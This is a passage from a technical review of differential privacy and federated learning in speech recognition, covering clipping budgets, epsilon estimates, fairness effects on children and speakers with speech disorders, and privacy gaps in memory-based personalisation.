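The imbalance between encoder and language model is probably only part of the explanation. When Luque and colleagues gave every adapter matrix the same limit, the WER reached 46.4% even with the encoder frozen, compared with 17.1% for limits based on size. By their parameter counts, the two methods give the average language-model matrix almost the same limit, 0.147 and 0.150.

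The missing factor may be the connector, which starts from random values in the TinyLlama and EuroLLM systems and so has more to learn than the other parts. The study lists 4,096 parameters for it, but the companion benchmark describes a layer that turns 1,536 numbers into 2,048, which would need about 3.1 million weights. If the larger figure is right, limits based on size would give the connector about 80% of the squared budget when the encoder is frozen, while equal limits would give it a few percent. Training the encoder as well would reduce the connector's share under both methods.

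### Separate clipping budgets

Luque and colleagues' solution is to fix the encoder's share of the squared budget in advance. If that share is α, the encoder's limit is C√α, and the language model and connector together have a limit of C√(1 − α). Within each part, the layers still share the budget by size. The longest update a client can send is then

√(αC² + (1 − α)C²) = C

As with Apple's per-layer limits, the maximum and the overall guarantee stay the same. The team chose α = 0.05, which leaves the language model about 99% of the limit it would otherwise have and sets the encoder's limits at about twice its typical update length.

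The idea of separate budgets is older. *A General Approach to Adding Differential Privacy to Iterative Training Procedures* (McMahan, Andrew and colleagues, 2018) described how to clip groups of parameters separately and calculate one guarantee for all of them.

### Word error rates

The table shows WERs for all eight languages combined. The adaptive method starts with limits based on size, then gives layers with longer updates a larger share.

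| Clipping method | TinyLlama, encoder frozen | TinyLlama, encoder trained | EuroLLM, encoder trained | Voxtral, encoder trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping or noise | 14.2% | 18.4% | 17.6% | 13.6% |
| One limit | 16.9% | 19.6% | 14.6% | 14.7% |
| Limits by size | 17.1% | 30.5% | 19.8% | – |
| Limits by size, adaptive | 16.6% | 26.0% | 18.5% | 14.1% |
| Separate budgets | 16.8% | 19.9% | 16.0% | 15.0% |

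Separate budgets avoid the damage that size-based limits cause in the TinyLlama system, but they are no better than a single limit. Repeated runs of the same method varied by up to two percentage points, so the difference between 19.6% and 19.9% is too small to matter, while the 11-point gap between a single limit and size-based limits is much too large to be chance.

Freezing the encoder works better than any of these methods for TinyLlama. It lowers the word error rate by about three points and removes the conflict between the encoder and the language model.

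In Voxtral, the language model's updates were only about 1.7 times as long as the encoder's, so reserving 5% of the squared budget for the encoder was far too little. Of the three methods tested, separate budgets gave the worst result and the adaptive method gave the best. Voxtral's connector was also already trained, so the smaller imbalance may not be the only reason for the difference.

EuroLLM appears to do better with noise than without it because the encoder's learning rate was too high and clipping limited the harm. When the team cut that learning rate to one-fiftieth, the WER without clipping or noise fell from 17.6% to 12.6%. With noise, the adaptive method reached 14.4%, separate budgets 15.1% and a single limit 15.3%.

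Luque and colleagues' explanation of the EuroLLM result contradicts their main argument. In an appendix, they write that the encoder's updates had been about ten times as long as those of individual language-model layers, but the measurements in the main text show that the encoder's updates were shorter. If so, a lower learning rate would have widened the gap. The adaptive method could still have benefited, because shorter encoder updates leave more of the budget for the language model.

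The case shows that a clipping rule that works in one speech model can ruin another, and that a component's parameter count is a poor guide to how much clipping it can tolerate. This agrees with earlier results outside speech. In *Exploring the Limits of Differentially Private Deep Learning with Group-wise Clipping*, He, Li and colleagues (2022) trained an image classifier at ε = 8. It reached 67.8% accuracy with a fixed limit for each layer and 73.9% with a single limit for the whole model. The relative lengths of the layers' gradients changed during training, so no fixed division suited every stage.

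In He and colleagues' experiments, limits that adapt during training matched or beat a single limit. But the lengths of the updates are themselves private, and He and colleagues spent 1% to 10% of their privacy budget estimating suitable limits. Luque and colleagues' adaptive method uses the clients' average update lengths, and they don't describe adding noise to these averages or counting them against the privacy budget. The method's WERs may therefore come with a weaker privacy guarantee than the others.

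### The missing ε

Luque and colleagues say they tracked privacy loss with Rényi differential privacy, but they give no ε or δ. The estimates below use only the study's published settings and do not come from the study itself.

Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, measures the privacy loss at an adjustable "order", here called a. One round with Gaussian noise costs a / (2σ²), where σ is the noise multiplier, and the costs of successive rounds add up. With σ = 0.1, one round costs 50a and 40 rounds cost 2,000a. The standard conversion to ordinary differential privacy, for which *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) provides a computer-checked proof, then gives

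ε = 2,000a + ln(1/δ) / (a − 1)

For δ = 0.00001, ε is lowest at a ≈ 1.076, where it equals 2,152 + 152, or about 2,300. This is the value for a client that takes part in every round. With a 30% chance of selection, the average client takes part in 12 rounds.

| Rounds in which the client takes part | Estimated ε |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98 |
| 12 | 770 |
| 40 | 2,300 |

These estimates assume that the attacker knows which rounds the client joined. Accounting for the random selection of clients would lower the total for the full training run, as would more exact accounting, but neither would bring it close to 10. Pelikan and colleagues calculated similarly high values for Apple's benchmark, with an ε of about 370 for a noise multiplier of 0.31 and 1,100 for 0.20, although with many more rounds and a smaller share of users in each.

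McMahan, Andrew and colleagues wrote that a noise multiplier of about 1 typically gives a reasonable guarantee. Reaching a multiplier of 1 without making the average noisier would take about 940 speakers per round instead of 94. With the same 94 speakers, the noise would have to be ten times as strong, and the published WERs don't show how well the recogniser would work with that much noise.

### Does the split protect speakers' voices?

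Luque and colleagues argue that separate budgets give the encoder 4.47 times as much protection, and that an attacker trying to reconstruct recordings from updates would learn 4.47 times less about a speaker's voice. The 4.47 figure is a ratio of noise levels. The encoder's updates have a maximum length of √0.05, or about 0.224, and dividing the noise of 0.1 by this length gives an effective noise multiplier of 0.447 for the encoder alone. Even at that level, the encoder's updates would have an estimated ε of about 170 over 40 rounds.

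The team ran no attack to test the claim. The lower limit reduces the maximum length of an encoder update, but it may leave a typical speaker more exposed. In the example above, a single limit shrinks the encoder's update from 0.20 to 0.05 because the language model's update is so long. With separate budgets, the encoder's update stays at 0.20, which is four times as large relative to the same noise. After the first few rounds, separate budgets clipped the encoder updates of only 5% to 14% of clients.

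The guarantee also doesn't protect speakers from the server's operator, the attacker who would benefit most. Luque and colleagues assume a trusted server that adds the noise, so the operator sees each client's update without it and could try the reconstruction attacks described earlier. Outsiders would see only the models the server releases, each based on about 94 speakers per round.

Protecting the encoder's updates may not be enough to hide a speaker's identity. The connector and language model train on the encoder's output, which can still carry clues to who is speaking. Separate budgets raise the effective noise multiplier for these two components by only 2.6%. A frozen encoder would have no updates that could leak information, and freezing it also gave better transcripts in the TinyLlama system.

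### Related work in 2026

Other teams have trained speech models joined to language models without adding noise, or have added noise when training language models that don't process speech. Ali, Falavigna and Brutti (2026), in *SpeechLLM Meets Federated Learning for End-to-End ASR*, came much closer to the accuracy of central training than Telefónica did. They joined TinyLlama to Microsoft's WavLM encoder and treated each of 251 LibriSpeech readers as a client. After 100 rounds the WER was 6.4%, compared with 6.1% for central training. Gradually lowering the learning rate helped, since ordinary federated averaging gave a WER of 7.9%.

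Mixing languages was much harder. When Ali and colleagues added 65 Italian readers to the same federated training, the WER on English rose to 16.8%. This may help explain the large gap in Telefónica's eight-language benchmark. The language model also did not improve accuracy here. WavLM with adapters but no language model reached a WER of 6.1% in federated training and 4.6% in central training. Ali and colleagues left differential privacy to future work.

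In *DP-LAC*, Mehmood, Xu and colleagues at Samsung (2026) trained TinyLlama with federated learning at stated values of ε, but on text rather than speech. They simulated 1,000 clients and adjusted the clipping limit without using extra private data during training. After an initial private estimate, the server lowers the limit by the same percentage as the model's error measure falls on a public dataset.

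In classifying film reviews as positive or negative, where guessing would be right about half the time, this method reached 67.7% accuracy at ε = 2, 78.1% at ε = 4 and 86.4% at ε = 8. Using a fixed limit gave 57.9%, 66.8% and 83.0%. Part of the advantage arose because the comparison set aside two-thirds of the other methods' privacy budget for tuning their settings.

*Modality-Decoupled Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Embodied Intelligence in 6G* (2026) applies separate clipping to robots, with a separate limit and noise setting for each part of the model that handles vision, language or movement. The limits adjust as the lengths of the gradients change, unlike the fixed division that failed in Voxtral. However, the privacy guarantee covers only a single demonstration, not everything one person contributed.

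## Private training for children's and impaired speech

Training with differential privacy (DP) can reduce accuracy much more for some speakers than for others. Children and people with speech disorders are at particular risk, because recognisers are already less accurate on their speech and few people in the training data sound like them. For a master's thesis at the University at Buffalo, *Privacy-Enhancing Federated Child Speech Recognition Using Machine Learning*, Lin (2026) used federated learning to train a recogniser for children's speech. Its word error rate (WER) was 9.2% without DP noise and 21.3% with it. Giving each simulated clinic a searchable memory of its own recordings lowered the WER with noise to about 11%, but the memory itself contains no noise and the privacy guarantee doesn't cover it.

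Other teams have used federated learning for elderly speech and for dysarthria, in which weak or poorly controlled muscles make speech hard to understand. These teams add no noise, so their privacy claims depend mainly on the audio staying with the speaker or the hospital.

### Why clipping and noise hurt rare voices

Speech recognisers make more errors for some groups of speakers than for others, even without privacy measures. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) cites a 2020 study by Koenecke and colleagues, in which five commercial systems had an average WER of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Larger versions of OpenAI's Whisper still do worse on children than on adults. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) notes that voice assistants often fail for people who stutter, and may cut off someone who pauses mid-sentence.

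Clipping and noise can widen these gaps. Suppose 19 adults and one child train a toy model with two parameters, the first for adult voices and the second for children's. Each adult's update is (1, 0). The child's is larger, (0, 10), because the model makes more mistakes on her speech. The updates add up to (19, 10).

With a clipping limit of 1, the adults' updates stay the same and the child's shrinks to (0, 1), so the sum becomes (19, 1). Noise of size 1 on each parameter is small compared with the adults' 19, but as large as the child's contribution. If ten children took part, their updates would add up to 10 and the noise would still be 1.

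A better algorithm could reduce this problem but not remove it. User-level DP limits what a model can learn from any one person, so the model can't learn much about a way of speaking that only one person in the training data uses.

Researchers first measured the unequal effects of private training outside speech. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019) found that private training reduced accuracy more for darker-skinned faces than for lighter-skinned ones, and more for tweets in African-American English. In federated language models, accuracy fell more for users with larger vocabularies.

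In *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020), private training on handwritten digits lowered accuracy by 68 percentage points for a digit that was rare in the training data and by 7 points for the common digits. But on two other datasets, Adult and Dutch, the minority group did not always lose more accuracy. The groups that lost the most had larger gradients, and their training was further from finished.

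*The Impact of Differential Privacy on Group Disparity Mitigation* (2024) found that DP widened the gaps between groups in ordinary training but narrowed them in robust training, which concentrates on the group with the highest error. The proposed explanation is that the noise DP adds makes the model less likely to fit its training data too closely.

### Evidence from speech

Leschanowsky and Das called the subject "underexplored" in *Examining the Interplay Between Privacy and Fairness for Speech Processing* (2024), and there is still little direct evidence for speech recognition. The WERs for private training at Apple and Google are averages over whole test sets. If noise raises an average WER by 1.3 points, the WER may have risen by 1.3 points for every speaker, or by 13 points for a tenth of them and not at all for the rest.

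*Differential privacy enables fair and accurate AI-based analysis of speech disorders* (Tayebi Arasteh, Lotfinia and colleagues, 2024) compares groups of speakers, but its model diagnoses speakers instead of transcribing them. The study used about 200 hours of German speech from 2,839 people. The model distinguished healthy speakers from people with dysarthria, a cleft lip and palate, or dysglossia, a disorder caused by the shape of the speech organs. With differential privacy at ε = 7.51, overall accuracy fell from 99.1% to 95.3%, so the model made about five times as many errors.

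| Condition and group | Training speakers with the condition | Accuracy without DP | Accuracy at ε = 7.51 | Accuracy at ε = 0.87 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleft lip and palate, under 15 | 290 | 99.8% | 96.1% | 89.7% |
| Cleft lip and palate, 15 to 29 | 37 | 97.8% | 87.4% | 86.2% |
| Dysarthria, female | 136 | 99.6% | 96.5% | 89.1% |
| Dysarthria, male | 112 | 98.6% | 94.6% | 82.6% |

For cleft lip and palate, accuracy at ε = 7.51 fell by 10.3 points among people aged 15 to 29 and by 3.7 points among children. This fits the explanation above, since the training data contained about eight times as many children with the condition as people aged 15 to 29. The size of the gap is uncertain because only 21 test speakers aged 15 to 29 had the condition.

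Weakening the privacy guarantee improved accuracy more for some groups than for others. Raising ε from 0.87 to 7.51 reduced the gap between male and female speakers with dysarthria from 6.5 points to 1.9. Among speakers with cleft lip and palate, it widened the gap between age groups from 3.4 points to 8.7, because accuracy rose by 6.5 points for children but barely rose for the older group.

The privacy guarantee is also weak. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues set δ to 0.001, which in the worst case would allow about two of the 1,979 training speakers' records to leak in full, even if each speaker had only one record.

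Noise reduces accuracy more when the dataset is small, as a second experiment with 100 Spanish speakers shows. Half of them had Parkinson's disease, so guessing who had it would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy fell from 81.8% without DP to 69.5% at ε = 7.42. With a model pre-trained on LibriSpeech audiobooks, accuracy was 78.8% at the stricter ε of 4.39. Models for rare conditions may therefore lose less accuracy if they are first trained on public recordings of general speech.

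### A classifier that gave everyone the same label

At very strict values of ε, a private model can ignore small groups completely. *Private Speech Classification without Collapse* describes models that label Common Voice recordings as male, female or other. The researchers chose this task because the three classes are very unequal in size, and they do not recommend using such models in practice.

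After training on 20,000 recordings at a reported ε of 0.12, the model gave every test recording the same label. Its published scores imply that overall accuracy would have been about 74%, because about that share of the test recordings had that label. But balanced accuracy, which counts all three classes equally, was 33%, no better than guessing. At ε = 0.50, balanced accuracy was 40%, and the model gave 93% of the recordings one label.

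The proposed remedy has three main parts:

1. Software rescales the features of each recording, so that loud and quiet recordings produce gradients of more similar length.
2. During private training, errors on rare classes count for more.
3. The private model, called the teacher, estimates label probabilities for 5,000 other recordings. A second model, the student, trains on these estimates and on the true labels, without noise. The developer releases only the student.

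The student's balanced accuracy was 45% at ε = 0.50, or 46% when the teacher had also trained on the recordings' metadata. At ε = 0.12 it was 35% to 36%, and the student still gave about 98% of recordings the same label.

Some of this improvement probably came from the true labels of the 5,000 extra recordings, which the privacy guarantee doesn't cover. At ε = 0.12, the audio-only teacher gave every recording the same label, so the student could learn little from it. The study doesn't include a student trained on the true labels alone, which would have shown how much the teacher contributed.

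The extra weight for rare classes may also make the reported values of ε too low. The software sets each class's weight from the number of its recordings in the current training group. If a group of 32 has one recording labelled "other" and a second one joins, the first one's weight falls by almost half, unless that weight was already at its upper or lower limit. The second recording then changes the first one's gradient as well as adding its own, the same problem that led Google's researchers to replace batch normalisation.

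### Children's stories and two simulated clinics

Lin used recordings of 377 children telling stories from pictures. Seventy-seven of them have developmental language disorder, which makes it hard to learn and use language. Lin set aside 30% of the data for testing and divided the rest at random between two simulated clinics, which fine-tuned a version of Whisper with 244 million parameters.

Each clinic clips the gradient of every audio segment and adds noise during its own training, so the server receives only noisy models. This protects the children from the server's operator and from the other clinic. With only two clinics, each can work out the model the other sent by subtracting its own from the average, but that model already contains the noise.

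| Training | Steps (per clinic if federated) | WER | WER with FedMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper before fine-tuning | – | 45.4% | – |
| Central, no noise | 8,000 | 9.1% | 7.7% |
| Federated, no noise | 8,000 | 9.2% | 7.8% |
| Federated, noise multiplier 0.5 | 8,000 | 23.1% | 11.5% |
| Federated, noise multiplier 0.5 | 24,000 | 16.8% | 10.1% |
| Federated, noise multiplier 1 | 16,000 | 24.0% | 11.7% |
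| Federated, noise multiplier 1 | 24,000 | 21.3% | 11.1% |

Federated training alone barely reduced accuracy, probably because the random division gave both clinics a similar mix of children. Real clinics might specialise in different ages or disorders, and their models would then diverge more. Adding noise more than doubled the WER, but the private recogniser still made less than half as many errors as Whisper did before fine-tuning.

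For a noise multiplier of 1, Lin gives ε = 4.9 and δ = 0.00001, calculated for four rounds of training, but the run with a WER of 21.3% had six rounds. If the calculation assumed the basic schedule of 8,000 steps, that run had three times as many steps. As a rule of thumb, ε grows with the square root of the number of steps, so the run's ε would then be about 8.5 or slightly higher.

Either value of ε covers only one audio segment. Each clinic had 1,889 segments from roughly 130 children, or about 14 per child. Covering everything a child said would multiply ε by 14, to about 70 for ε = 4.9 and about 120 for ε = 8.5. Values that high give parents no meaningful guarantee that the finished model won't reveal their child's data.

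Lin doesn't report separate WERs for children with and without the language disorder, but the thesis does compare their average number of words per utterance, which can help in diagnosis. In the correct transcripts, the average is 35.2 for children with typical development and 29.3 for those with the disorder. In one run with a noise multiplier of 0.5, the recogniser kept inserting the word "and", and the averages became 36.0 and 36.3. The noise had added about seven words per utterance for children with the disorder and fewer than one for the others, which hid the difference a clinician would look for.

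This is weak evidence of unequal harm in speech recognition. With twice as much noise, the averages were 36.0 and 30.4, close to those for the correct transcripts, so chance must have played a large part. Lin concludes that the difference between the groups remains statistically significant under DP, but even in the correct transcripts its p-value is 0.066, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

### How FedMem works

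FedMem adapts the finished recogniser to one client without any further training. Lin took the method from *Communication-Efficient Personalized Federated Learning for Speech-to-Text Tasks* (2024). It has two stages:

1. **Building the memory.** The clinic runs its own training recordings through the recogniser together with their correct transcripts. For each word piece in a transcript, it stores the recogniser's internal state, a list of 768 numbers, and the word piece that came next.
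2. **Using the memory.** When the recogniser transcribes a new recording, software finds the 16 stored states closest to the current one and looks up what followed them. Closer states count for more. The result is a second set of probabilities for the next word piece.

The software then mixes the two sets:

p = λ × p_memory + (1 − λ) × p_recogniser

Suppose a child says "giraffe". The recogniser gives "giraffe" a probability of 40% and "draft" 50%. The memory gives them 90% and 5%. With λ = 0.3, the mixture gives "giraffe" 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 55% and "draft" about 37%, so the memory corrects the mistake by making "giraffe" the more likely word.

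The thesis gives two WERs for the final private recogniser with FedMem, 11.88% in the abstract (λ = 0.4) and 11.08% in the results table (λ = 0.3). The abstract attributes a 2.80-point increase in WER to privacy, comparing 11.88% with the WER of central training without FedMem. But FedMem also improves recognisers trained without noise. When both use FedMem, the private recogniser's WER is 3.3 points higher than that of the federated recogniser trained without noise.

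The benefit could be smaller in other settings. Lin chose λ by trying several values on the test data, and at λ = 0.5 the WER was 16.3%. The children were also telling stories from a standard set of pictures, which is more repetitive than ordinary conversation, so a clinic's memory already contained many of the words and phrases in the test recordings.

### The memory is outside the guarantee

Lin writes that FedMem keeps the same privacy guarantee. The guarantee holds for the model that the server receives and shares, because the memory never leaves the clinic, but it doesn't cover the transcripts that the clinic's recogniser produces using the memory.

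Suppose the memory holds a recording in which one child mentions a Doctor Meyer, and the shared recogniser alone gives "Meyer" a probability close to zero at that point in a sentence. If the closest stored states all come from that child's recording, the mixture can raise the probability to as much as 30%. Without the recording, it would stay close to zero. DP at any ordinary ε would rule out such a jump, unless δ were about 0.3.

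Someone who can send audio to the clinic's recogniser could therefore try noise masking, the attack that replaces a name with noise, on a system that stores what other children said. The risk depends on who shares a memory. If each family kept its own memory on its own device, the transcripts could reveal a child's words only to people with access to that device. But a memory built from one child's recordings would be much smaller than one built from 130 children's, and Lin did not test how well the smaller one would work.

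### Federated learning for dysarthric and elderly speech

Zhong, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Regularized Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Dysarthric and Elderly Speech Recognition*, treated each of 16 dysarthric speakers in the UASpeech collection as one client. Together the speakers had 17.8 hours of training audio, all of it single words. The team started from HuBERT, a speech model already fine-tuned on audiobooks, and tried three penalties to stop the clients' models from drifting apart:

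- One is the FedProx penalty, which keeps a client's parameters close to those of the shared model.
- Another penalises a client's internal representations for moving away from the average over all clients.
- The third feeds a client's internal representations into the shared model and penalises the client if its own predictions differ from the result.

A follow-up, *Towards Personalized Federated Learning for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (Zhong, Geng and colleagues, 2026), gave each speaker a partly personal model. The table shows WER on UASpeech for speakers grouped by how easily listeners understand them.

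| Intelligibility | Central training | Federated averaging | With all three penalties | With personal models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 64.0% | 72.4% | 71.5% | 69.0% |
| Low | 34.9% | 38.8% | 38.2% | 37.3% |
| Medium | 21.4% | 22.8% | 22.5% | 21.2% |
| High | 6.1% | 6.7% | 6.2% | 6.2% |
| All | 28.9% | 32.0% | 31.5% | 30.4% |

Federated training, which keeps the recordings apart, raised the word error rate by 8.4 percentage points for the least intelligible speakers and by 0.7 points for the most intelligible. The relative increases were similar, at 13% and 11%, but the least intelligible speakers could barely use the recogniser even before the increase.

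The penalties recovered less than a fifth of the overall loss. Averaging the models after every batch brought the WER close to that of central training, but made training take about nine times as long.

Zhong and colleagues also used interviews with older people, some with Alzheimer's disease, from the DementiaBank Pitt collection. Federated averaging over ten clients raised the WER from 23.5% to 25.8%. On the evaluation recordings, the WER rose by 2.5 points for the older people and 0.9 for the clinicians who interviewed them. On the larger development set, the increases were 2.5 and 2.1 points.

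### Grouping similar speakers

The personal models share their lower layers, and the server computes a separate average of the upper layers for each speaker. Speakers whose models or internal representations are similar get more weight in each other's averages. Similarity is measured by cosine, as with voiceprints, and the server turns it into a weight by computing e^similarity and dividing by the sum of these values.

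Suppose Ana's similarity is 1 to herself, 0.8 to Ben and 0 to Chloe. The exponentials of these scores are 2.72, 2.23 and 1, and dividing each by their total gives weights of 46%, 37% and 17%. The server blends these weights with each speaker's share of the data. In the main experiments on UASpeech, the similarity weights made up 80% of the blend.

This helped the least intelligible speakers most, lowering their WER by 2.5 points. On TORGO, which has eight dysarthric speakers, it lowered the overall WER from 11.8% to 11.3% and the WER for severe cases from 19.1% to 18.0%. Ordinary central training had an overall WER of 9.4%. In both collections, the test recordings came from the same people as the training recordings, so the WER would probably be higher for a new speaker.

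Other researchers group recordings instead of comparing pairs of speakers. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (*A Cluster-based Personalized Federated Learning Strategy*, 2024) used clusters to handle the variation within the speech of each patient with Alzheimer's disease. Yang, Tzeng and Lee (*Personalized Federated Learning with Fuzzy Clustering for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*) let a recording belong partly to several groups, for example 70% to one and 30% to another, and trained a model for each group. This lowered the WER from 40.5% with federated averaging to 34.1% on recordings of people with Alzheimer's disease, and from 26.3% to 21.6% on TORGO. The TORGO figures aren't comparable with those of Zhong and colleagues, because the two teams used different models and divided the data differently.

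### What the server learns about patients

None of these dysarthria and dementia studies reports an ε. Zhong and colleagues' first study relies on keeping the audio on the client. The second adds "Privacy Amplification", in which each client computes its average representation from a random 20% of its recordings. But random selection can only strengthen an existing privacy guarantee, and this method has none because it adds no noise.

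The team also argues that averaging makes it very hard to reconstruct what a speaker said. That may be true, but the averages must still contain some information about the voice or the disorder, because the server uses them to measure how similar speakers are. The models that clients send can reveal more, since Al-Ali and colleagues could often detect dysarthria from an update.

Grouping also makes these leaks harder to prevent. Secure aggregation would hide each speaker's model from the server, but the server needs the individual models to compute a different average for each person. Yang and colleagues' server also collects measurements of the clients' speech to form the groups. For the Alzheimer's recordings, the best combination of measurements included how often people paused and how fast they spoke. The team chose these measurements because they reflect cognitive decline, so the server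 receives clues to a patient's illness even though the audio never leaves the hospital.
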